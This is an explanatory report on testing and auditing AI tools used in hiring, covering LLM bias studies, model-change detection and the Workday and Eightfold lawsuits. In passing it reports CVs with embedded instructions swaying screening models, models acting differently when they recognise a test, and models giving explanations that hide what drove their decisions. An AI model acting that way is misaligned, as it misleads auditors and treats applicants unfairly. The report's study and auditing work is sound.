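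ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and federal rules against discrimination. It expects the whole package to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

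Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the change. Some replied that the cards' real readers are the staff who choose and oversee a hospital's tools, not the clinicians who use them. This seems the better argument, since nurses aren't expected to study training data before answering an alarm. Nonalgorithmic adds that many such tools fall outside the FDA's review, and advises hospitals to require the 31 items in their contracts. A large hospital group may be able to insist on this, but a small one has less bargaining power.

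### Which hospitals test their tools

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals in a national survey said they used predictive AI in 2024. The table shows how many of these hospitals evaluated it.

| Evaluation in 2024 | At least some models | All or most models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
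| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Performance after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The figures are self-reported, and about half of the hospitals didn't respond. The figures also don't show how good the tests were, since a hospital that checked the tool on 50 patients could give the same answer as one that ran a study like Michigan's.

Paige Nong and colleagues' analysis of the 2023 survey gave lower figures. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% tested them for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Chang and colleagues' 2023 figures are similar (63% and 44%) for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models, so the two analyses may differ mainly in whether they count hospitals that tested only a few. Hospitals were less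 likely to test tools for billing or outpatient follow-up than tools that predict risks to inpatients.

*Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, reports that hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had high profit margins, belonged to larger groups or had built their own models. Rural hospitals were less likely to, as were critical access hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and are far from any other hospital. Nong and colleagues suggest that some hospitals lack money or technical staff, while others underestimate the risks or think testing isn't required.

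Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure a tool's detection rate precisely. One with 1,000 visits a year and a sepsis rate of 3% would see 30 cases. If the tool caught 18 of them, its true detection rate could be from about 42% to 75%. Several small hospitals could run the same test and combine their results without sharing patients' records, as the four systems did for Epic's model. They would still need to look at each hospital's figures separately, since an average across those four systems would have hidden how much more often the alarm was wrong in Michigan.

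## Tools built on large language models

Epic developed its sepsis alarm itself, but many vendors now build on another company's model. A large language model (LLM) learns from vast amounts of text and responds to written instructions, known as prompts. Vendors reach models from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. A vendor of CV-screening software can send the model a job advertisement and a CV, tell it to act as a recruiter, and show the employer the score it returns. The tool is a black box to the employer, and even the vendor usually can't see the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers.

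### Three layers

| Layer | Who controls it | What it includes in a CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | Weights, training and built-in safeguards |
| Application | Vendor | Prompts, scoring rules and filters |
| Local data and settings | Buyer | Job advertisements, company description, cut-off score and applicants |

Developers often publish a system card, which reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards, when they release the model. The card covers only the underlying model, because the developer doesn't know what prompt a vendor will write or who will apply for a job. If a vendor answers a question about bias by forwarding the developer's card, the buyer has evidence about only one component of the vendor's product.

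A vendor's prompt can greatly affect how easily applicants can manipulate a hiring tool. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four LLMs on 210 CVs and 14 job descriptions. When applicants' CVs included requests to the model, the risk of a decision in their favour was about 96%. It fell below 6% when the prompt clearly separated the CV's text from the employer's rules. An employer couldn't learn from a developer's system card whether its vendor's prompt does this.

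### Swapping names

Researchers often test for bias by giving a model two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Economists have long done the same with human recruiters. In one experiment at 108 large American firms, applicants with distinctively white names heard back 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated that experiment with 14 models and 24,024 pairs of applicants per model. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and none significantly favoured white names. Most of the later models also favoured women. The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations, but they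 tested only one model from the older generation.

The average gap understates how often the name mattered. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. About 2,180 of these favoured the Black applicant and 1,460 the white one, so most of the differences cancelled out in the average. Swapping one white name for another might also change some answers, so race may not explain all 15%.

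An employer with access to a tool can run this kind of test itself. The usual statistic, McNemar's test, ignores pairs that received the same answer:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Here *b* counts the pairs in which only the first group's applicant passed, and *c* counts those in which only the second group's did. A result above 3.84 is significant by the usual convention. If an employer tests 1,000 pairs and finds that *b* is 30 and *c* is 12, the pass rates differ by only 1.8 percentage points, but the result is 6.9. With 1,000 real applicants from each group and selection rates near 50%, the same gap could easily arise by chance. Paired tests therefore help small employers that have too few applicants to detect a disparity. But they measure only how the tool responds to the changed signal, and real groups of applicants may differ in many other ways.

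### What realistic context brought out

Gao and colleagues gave the models little more than the employer's name, the job title, the location and a short profile. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models with prompts more like those an employer would use. Karvonen is an independent researcher, and Marks works at Anthropic, which developed one of the models they tested.

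Karvonen and Marks began with two tests from earlier studies, in which telling a model not to discriminate had been enough to remove most bias. One test used real CVs from IT workers and changed the names to signal race and sex. They averaged the results over four anti-bias instructions. In this simple setting, the gap in interview rates was about two percentage points or less for all four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

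The researchers then kept the anti-bias instructions and added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Adding Meta's details raised the gap for Mistral Small from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

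Small changes to the task had effects that would have been hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so the researchers replaced it with an older version for that test. The researchers suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was responsible for the gap, but the gap persisted after they removed that language.

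This is a problem for any vendor that tests its prompt once and sells the tool to many employers. The buyer supplies the company description, and in this experiment adding one turned a good result into a bad one. Whether such a gap would fail the four-fifths rule depends on how selective the employer is. An 11-point gap passes if the interview rates are 80% and 69%, which give an impact ratio of 0.86, but fails if they are 40% and 29%, which give a ratio of 0.73.

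Reading the model's explanations wouldn't have revealed the problem. The researchers searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or sex as a reason. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. Its written reasoning never acknowledged the signal. An employer that buys a tool because it "explains every decision" may therefore get a plausible reason for each rejection and still miss a pattern of bias.

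Karvonen and Marks found a more reliable remedy than instructions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it read text about different groups, and used the difference between the groups' averages as a "direction" for race or sex. While the model screened CVs, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Vendors that rent a closed model through an API can't use this method, because it requires access to the model's internals.

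The experiment has limits as an estimate of bias in real hiring. The CVs came from one occupation, the prompts mostly lacked a full job description, and the study compared only Black with white candidates and men with women. All the models are at least a year old. But whatever the exact size of the gaps, the lesson for testing is that buyers need results for the tool as they will use it, with their own company description, job advertisements and selection threshold.

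### When the names are gone

Some vendors remove names before the model reads a CV. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is enough to prevent bias. The researchers wrote a neutral CV for each of 100 jobs in Singapore, then created 40 versions of each with different languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. None of the jobs required a particular language or ethnicity.

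The 18 models still favoured some groups. Chinese men ranked highest on average, and Malay and Indian women were generally near the bottom. When models compared each version of the CV with the neutral one, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. One model could identify an applicant's ethnicity almost perfectly when the CV listed languages, but did very badly when the researchers removed them. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that its tool never receives names, even though the tool responds to ethnicity.

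A model might legitimately prefer some activities, since membership in a robotics club could indicate technical skill. But when the researchers changed only the languages, all four models tested still favored the Chinese-associated version most often. Asking the models to explain their choices slightly widened the average gap between groups, but the effect varied too much between models to show a clear pattern. In Karvonen and Marks' experiment, asking for reasoning had removed a gap, at least until the hiring became more selective.

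### Why the studies disagree

Tan and colleagues found an advantage for Singapore's ethnic majority, while Karvonen and Marks found one for an American minority. Both results can be right because the groups, signals and tasks all differed. The type of model also matters. Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that measure how similar a CV is to a job description instead of answering questions about the CV. Their experiment, which *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses, produced about nine million scores and found a preference for white-associated names.

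Language models can favour women in hiring but disadvantage them in pay. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when evaluating Japanese CVs, and that explicit fairness instructions didn't solve the problem. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, but recommended lower pay for women. With some models, a woman would have earned about 89 cents for every dollar paid to a man.

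*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) also found a pay gap, but a much smaller one. The researchers made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary. Estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. But they had also changed some of the wording, so a man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". When they repeated the test on 300 CVs with the same wording for both sexes, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models if the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four if it described a senior HR expert.

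An employer that checks only who gets an interview could conclude that its tool favours women, then use the same model to set salary offers that disadvantage them. The employer needs to test each decision separately.

Tests for race and sex bias can also miss other disparities. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) tracked 12 model versions and found that race and sex bias had lessened but bias related to education persisted. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) traced an increase in age bias in the Olmo family of models to one stage of training, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. The same stage most improved the models' ability to choose applicants by their skills and experience, so a developer couldn't simply skip it. The study also found that different models share biases, so an applicant whom one employer's tool rejects unfairly may face the same bias at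 the next employer.

### Testing whether the tool picks the better candidate

None of these gaps shows whether a model can recognise a good applicant. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, developed a test for this that an employer can build from its own job advertisements:

1. List the required and preferred qualifications for the job.
2. Write a CV that has all the required ones.
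3. Make a weaker version by deleting one, two or three of them, or a stronger version by adding preferred qualifications.
4. Show the tool both CVs in random order and count how often it picks the stronger one.
5. Show it pairs of equally qualified candidates too, and count how often it correctly declares a tie.

Castleman and colleagues had two LLMs write CVs for 186 job descriptions. When candidates differed by one qualification, GPT-5 chose the stronger one in 83% to 90% of pairs, depending on which LLM wrote the CVs. When they differed by three, it was right at least 98% of the time. About 90% of GPT-5's errors were ties, which a recruiter could resolve. Llama 3.1 8B did worse, and in about two-thirds of its errors it picked the weaker candidate.

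Many models also chose between equally qualified candidates instead of declaring a tie. Some justified the choice with invented differences, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. When the models couldn't declare a tie, several chose white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

The test is easier than real recruitment, where one applicant may have a better degree and another more experience. Accuracy fell by nine percentage points on average when the researchers started from real CVs. A tool that fails this test is probably unsuitable, but one that passes still needs a trial on real applicants.

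### Repeated trials

An LLM can give different answers to the same question, so a tool may get something right once and wrong the next time. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in *c* of *n* trials. The chance that *k* trials drawn at random from these are all correct is

$$\text{all-}k\text{ success} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If the model is right in five of six trials, its single-try accuracy is 83%. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four trials contain no mistake, so its chance of being right in all four is 33%.

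*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions came in groups of four close variants that differed in details such as names or layout. The strictest score required a model to answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers. The top five of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strictest score. The table shows some of these five alongside weaker models.

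| Model | Single try | Same question, four times | Four variants, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, 16 answers in a row would all be right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Clustering is good for the average user but bad for anyone whose case resembles one of those questions, since trying again won't help.

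These figures don't measure how reliably the models screen CVs. The researchers, who work at Google, kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Misreading an image was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and on text questions alone, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. People scored 91% on the original version of each question. The results are still a good reason not to treat a single score as proof of reliability. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

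For a CV-screening tool, the equivalent check is to submit the same applications several times, then again with harmless changes such as reordered sections. Suppose a tool considers 100 applicants, always passes the same 45, always rejects another 45, and passes each of the remaining ten half the time. Its selection rate will be close to 50% on every run, so it would appear stable in an audit of selection rates, even though the outcome for those ten applicants depends on luck.

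### Silent updates

All these results describe a model at the time of the test. Developers often let vendors request a fixed version (version pinning) so that a new release doesn't change the vendor's product. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that users have no practical way to confirm that they are getting the same model. A provider may switch to a compressed version to save money, alter the model to block a new form of misuse, or change the computers that run it.

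Some changes to these tools are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one model. In the same year, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions three times, and the company blamed rogue employees or a bad update.

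The 2025 method for detecting changes uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. The researchers send only the letter "x" and record these probabilities for the start of the reply. They repeat this several times, because the probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, and later test whether the averages have moved by more than chance would explain. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at one OpenAI model's prices. They monitored 189 services for over four months and found, for example, nine likely changes across 14 services from one provider, Fireworks. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, provide the probabilities.

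The 2026 method needs only the model's replies. It finds prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first words, because even a tiny change in the model can make one word much more likely. Suppose the model used each word half the time. If it hasn't changed, three trials of one prompt will all start with the same word 25% of the time. With five such prompts, the chance of this happening on every one is about one in 1,000, so that result would strongly suggest a change.

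With this method, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes in eight of 53 services over 23 days. Together AI's public log explained one change, which occurred when the company began answering requests for one Mistral model with a different, larger one. The researchers chose cheap services, so the rate may not apply to the large developers' own APIs. A detected change means only that earlier test results may no longer apply, not that the tool has become less accurate or less fair.

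### Paying for one model and getting another

In the worst case, a seller advertises one model and secretly supplies another. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell them. They tested 24 services from three resellers with a "fingerprint" method, which compares a service's answers to chosen questions with the answers known models give. Eleven services (46%) failed, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right through Google's API but only about 37% through the resellers.

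A fingerprint match is evidence, but not proof, of which model produced an answer. The researchers don't extend their findings to the 14 other resellers they identified or to official channels. Still, a buyer can reasonably ask whether its vendor gets the model directly from the developer or from an authorised distributor.

Other detection methods need a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) statistically compares two sets of answers, one from the API and one from a reference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the API with an authentic copy that the checker runs locally. This works for open-weight models, but a vendor can't download a copy of a closed one.

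A dishonest provider could also try to evade the check. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model, or that mix answers from the genuine model and a cheaper one. If a provider sends a random 5% of requests to the cheaper model, a checker who sends 20 queries has a 36% chance of never reaching it.

An employer has a harder task than these researchers because it can reach the model only through the vendor's software. It can still keep a fixed set of test job applications, run them several times when it accepts the tool, and repeat the test every month. If the scores shift by more than they did between the first runs, some part of the tool has changed, though the employer won't know which. It can then ask the vendor which model version the tool uses and when the prompt last changed.

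### Proving a score without revealing the model

Cryptography offers a way to tie a test result to a particular model while keeping its weights secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For a fairness score, it could work as follows:

1. The vendor computes a short code from the model's weights and a secret random number, and publishes it. This is the commitment. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the vendor can't later pass off different weights as the ones it committed to.
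2. The vendor and the checker agree on test data and a formula, such as the impact ratio.
3. The vendor runs the test privately and produces a proof that the committed weights, the agreed data and the formula give the stated score.
4. The checker verifies the proof against the commitment. A false score has a negligible chance of passing.
5. When the tool is in use, the vendor proves that each decision came from the committed model.

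Without the last step, the vendor could prove a score for one model and serve another. Proving every decision multiplies the computation, since each CV needs its own proof.

Researchers have built working fairness proofs for models smaller than LLMs. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents one for fully connected networks, which are much simpler than LLMs. *FairZK* (2025) describes a faster system that took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM, has about 170 times as many weights.

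FairZK gets much of its speed by skipping step 2. It calculates fairness from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, not from the model's answers on a particular dataset. This therefore isn't an impact ratio for any employer's applicants, and a buyer would need to know how the two measures relate before relying on FairZK's result.

Secure hardware can already handle larger models. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called an enclave, that even the computer's owner can't inspect or alter. The hardware signs a statement of what ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) used enclaves on Amazon's cloud to run three safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 questions from each. The signed statement included codes identifying the model, the test program and the test data, so an outsider could check that nobody had swapped any of them.

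The checker has to trust the hardware's maker and the cloud company, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics. The researchers also compressed the model to save memory, which made it somewhat less accurate. Their signed result applies to the compressed version, so a vendor that serves the full model would need another test.

Neither technique shows whether the test was worth running. Some of New York City's published bias audits used scores from a random number generator, and a vendor could produce a valid proof of an impact ratio calculated from those scores. It could also prove a ratio pooled across employers that hides a disparity at one of them, or prove equal selection rates when the buyer cares about good candidates the tool rejects. Results also depend on the prompt as well as the weights. In Karvonen and Marks' simple test, a vendor could have proved that Mistral Small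 had a gap of only two points, and the proof would have remained valid after an employer added its company description to the prompt and the gap grew to 11.

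## Workday and purchasing rules: who is liable and what vendors must disclose

Proving a score cryptographically requires the vendor's cooperation, but a court can order an unwilling vendor to hand over evidence. *Mobley v. Workday* is the main American test of how far such an order reaches for hiring tools. The case may also settle whether rejected applicants can hold the vendor liable as well as the employer.

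### Mobley's claims and Workday's defence

Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the company's latest court filings. Many customers use the software to take job applications. The lawsuit challenges three optional features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants whom a recruiter might want to contact.

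Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 on and every employer turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. He alleges that Workday's tools were trained on biased data, and that some employers also used personality tests on which people with depression tend to do worse.

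Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. It said the software compares applicants' qualifications with those the employer wants, and that it isn't trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That last point is a good answer to a charge of deliberate discrimination, but it doesn't rule out adverse impact, because an application may still give the year the applicant left college, which suggests their age.

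Mobley's rejections are weaker evidence of bias than they first appear. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing Reuters, reports the plaintiffs' claim that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. Real chances vary widely between jobs and applicants, but on a platform this large, some people will get long runs of rejections even without bias. Mobley's rejections are still a reason to look at the data, which he didn't have when he sued.

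### The 2024 ruling on vendors as agents

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him rewrite it. Her ruling on the second version, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), let most of the case go ahead. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she decided what Workday could be liable for without deciding what it had done.

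The federal laws against discrimination by race, sex, age and disability apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that a company becomes an agent when an employer delegates to it a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. It made no difference to her that software did the work, because earlier courts had looked at which function the employer delegated, not how the agent performed it.

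She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and deletes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly take part in that decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly built its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that if agents could not be held liable, it seemed nobody would be.

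Workday won on other points. Lin held that it wasn't an employment agency, since Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't the same as intending them. Mobley may try to revive those claims if he finds evidence of intent.

A 1:50 a.m. rejection suggests automation, but it could come from a simple rule that the employer wrote, such as turning away anyone without a required licence. Software applying such a rule would be much closer to the spreadsheet. Under the ruling, whether a vendor is an agent may therefore depend on each customer's settings and on whether the customer's recruiters read the applications anyway. A similar question decides whether New York City's bias audit law covers a tool.

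### From one applicant to 15,000

On May 16, 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claims. This let Mobley's lawyers notify other applicants aged 40 or over, who could then choose to join. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), Mobley only had to allege adequately at this stage that the applicants faced a common policy, the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" them. Workday could ask the court to break up the collective once both sides had gathered evidence.

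More than 15,000 people joined, but gathering the evidence went slowly. In January 2026, two days before a major filing was due, Lin criticised Mobley's lawyers in *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). The lawyers had received Workday's customer list in October 2025 but hadn't subpoenaed any of the customers. They also appeared to have left whole batches of Workday's documents unopened for months.

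Three more plaintiffs joined the case, and on June 22, 2026 Lin ruled on their latest complaint. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Applicants in other states may therefore be able to use California law against a California vendor. She also held that the vendor's liability under that law is direct, so plaintiffs don't have to prove a case against the employer first. She dismissed one woman's new claim of bias against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it.

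In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective. It argues that:

- for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored or screened them at all;
- two different companies built the three features, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them;
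- recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge the question of agency job by job;
- the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data they obtained don't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

Workday adds that the applicants describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence, because people who join a lawsuit over rejection will mostly report having been rejected, whatever software the employer used. A much better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at both sets of employers. If older applicants did worse only where the features were on, that would suggest the software was the cause, and if the gap was the same at both, that would suggest another cause. The test needs applicants' ages, or a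 rough substitute such as graduation years.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools are biased or that they aren't.

### What discovery can reach

Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents, data and testimony from the other. Mobley's lawyers used it to get information that an ordinary customer wouldn't, but not the test results a buyer would most want.

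| Evidence | Outcome in the Workday case | What one customer can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| List of the vendor's customers | Workday produced it | No |
| Which employers switched the features on | Known for about 600 employers | Its own settings |
| Code, chosen data and results of internal bias tests | Protected as legal advice | Only what the vendor volunteers |
| Applicants' records | Plaintiffs must seek them from the employers | Its own applicants |
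| Workday's reports on its own workforce | Court ordered production | No |

The court dispute over the bias tests lasted a year. Mobley's lawyers first asked for the group membership, such as race or age, of the people in the data Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted this in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). The answer seems odd, because a bias test has to sort people into groups somehow. Workday may have estimated the groups, or the request may have described the data too narrowly.

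In May 2026 Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the tests themselves. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, written by lawyers who defend employers, gives three reasons: Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, the tests were meant to get legal advice and not to run the business, and the company had never sent the results to a regulator. Having a lawyer order the tests wouldn't have been enough. Raw records aren't privileged, and according to a law-firm article summarised by PYMNTS, Workday had to produce the historical data behind its audits. Lin upheld Beeler's decision in June.

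Workday had also published an "AI Fact Sheet" stating that it tests for bias. The plaintiffs argued that a company can't advertise its tests and then hide them. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, Beeler disagreed because mentioning that tests exist isn't the same as relying on their results. A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and keep a bad result secret, even from people suing over that bias. If the vendor told the court that its tests had found no bias, it would probably have to disclose the tests.

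Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction. This is sensible legal advice but bad for buyers. It gives vendors a new reason to refuse customers who ask for the results, since sharing them could undermine legal privilege. A vendor could also test privately and commission a public audit only after the results look good. Houston Harbaugh recommends keeping legal and compliance tests separate, which leaves at least one set of results that buyers can ask for.

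Workday's contract states that each customer owns its own data (CDF Labor Law, 2026), so Beeler found that Workday didn't control the applicants' records and couldn't be made to produce them. Some employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Workday had suggested subpoenaing employers, according to Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025). Workday's customers may therefore have to search their hiring records for a case in which they aren't defendants.

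Beeler did order Workday to produce workforce reports, which are a modest substitute. Workday uses its own tools to hire, so the reports may show what Workday knew about disparities. But the standard federal form counts only employees, by job, race and sex, and not rejected applicants, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from it.

### Eightfold: is a score a consumer report?

The plaintiffs in a newer lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold*, don't need to prove any disparity. Two job applicants filed it in January 2026 against Eightfold AI, which sells software that scores how well applicants match a job. They argue that this "Match Score" is a consumer report, like a credit or background check. They rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which dates from 1970, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026).

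According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold compiled their personal data without the disclosures and consent the law requires. They also allege that it labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert" before anyone had read their applications.

The case will probably depend on whether Eightfold's scores are "consumer reports" and whether the company is a "consumer reporting agency". The law covers reports on matters such as a person's character and reputation when an employer uses them to evaluate that person for a job. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that a tool which only arranges facts, such as job titles and dates, is less likely to produce a consumer report than one that infers someone's "hireability" or cultural fit. Only a consumer reporting agency can issue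 such a report, and Eightfold said in its April 2026 motion to dismiss that it isn't one. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the motion as saying that Eightfold makes software employers use internally to analyse information the applicants provided. Eightfold has also said that it doesn't scrape social media. If that is right, its product looks less like a credit bureau's file and more like a tool for analysing the employer's own records.

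If the plaintiffs win, employers that use such scores would also have to tell applicants about the report and get their permission first. Before rejecting an applicant because of a score, they would have to send a copy of the report and allow a reasonable time for a reply, then send a second notice if they still rejected the applicant. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) adds that the vendor would need each employer to certify that it follows these rules.

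The two cases would expose different faults. Workday's plaintiffs need data on thousands of people to show bias, but a single Eightfold applicant could spot that the software had missed a degree or invented a gap in employment. That applicant couldn't tell whether the tool scores older people lower on average, so a vendor could send every notice the FCRA requires and still sell a biased tool.

### Who answers for a biased tool in December 2026

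The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that would normally investigate, has stopped doing so. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, the legal term for cases about adverse impact. That September the commission ordered its staff to close all such investigations. Maatman and colleagues report that Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, sued the commission for dropping hers. A judge ruled in November 2025 that she had no standing and suggested that she sue Amazon instead. In 2024 the commission had supported Mobley in court, citing guidance on AI that it later deleted.

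Executive orders don't repeal statutes, so applicants can still sue over adverse impact under federal law. But they now have to find and pay for the evidence themselves, and companies may be able to withhold their test results as privileged. An employer is still liable when a vendor's tool rejects an applicant, although the 2024 Workday ruling may allow the applicant to sue the vendor also. A contract can require the vendor to repay the employer's losses, but it can't stop a rejected applicant from suing the employer.

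California's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect on October 1, 2025. Under them, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. A court can consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and how the company responded. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years. The rules fit awkwardly with the Workday privilege ruling, because a vendor has to reveal its tests to get credit for them and may look as if it never tested if it keeps them privileged. Employers therefore have a good reason to run tests they would be willing to show a judge.

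Illinois' HB 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to notify workers and applicants when AI helps make employment decisions. By contrast, Texas' HB 149, which took effect the same day, prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate, and states that disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent.

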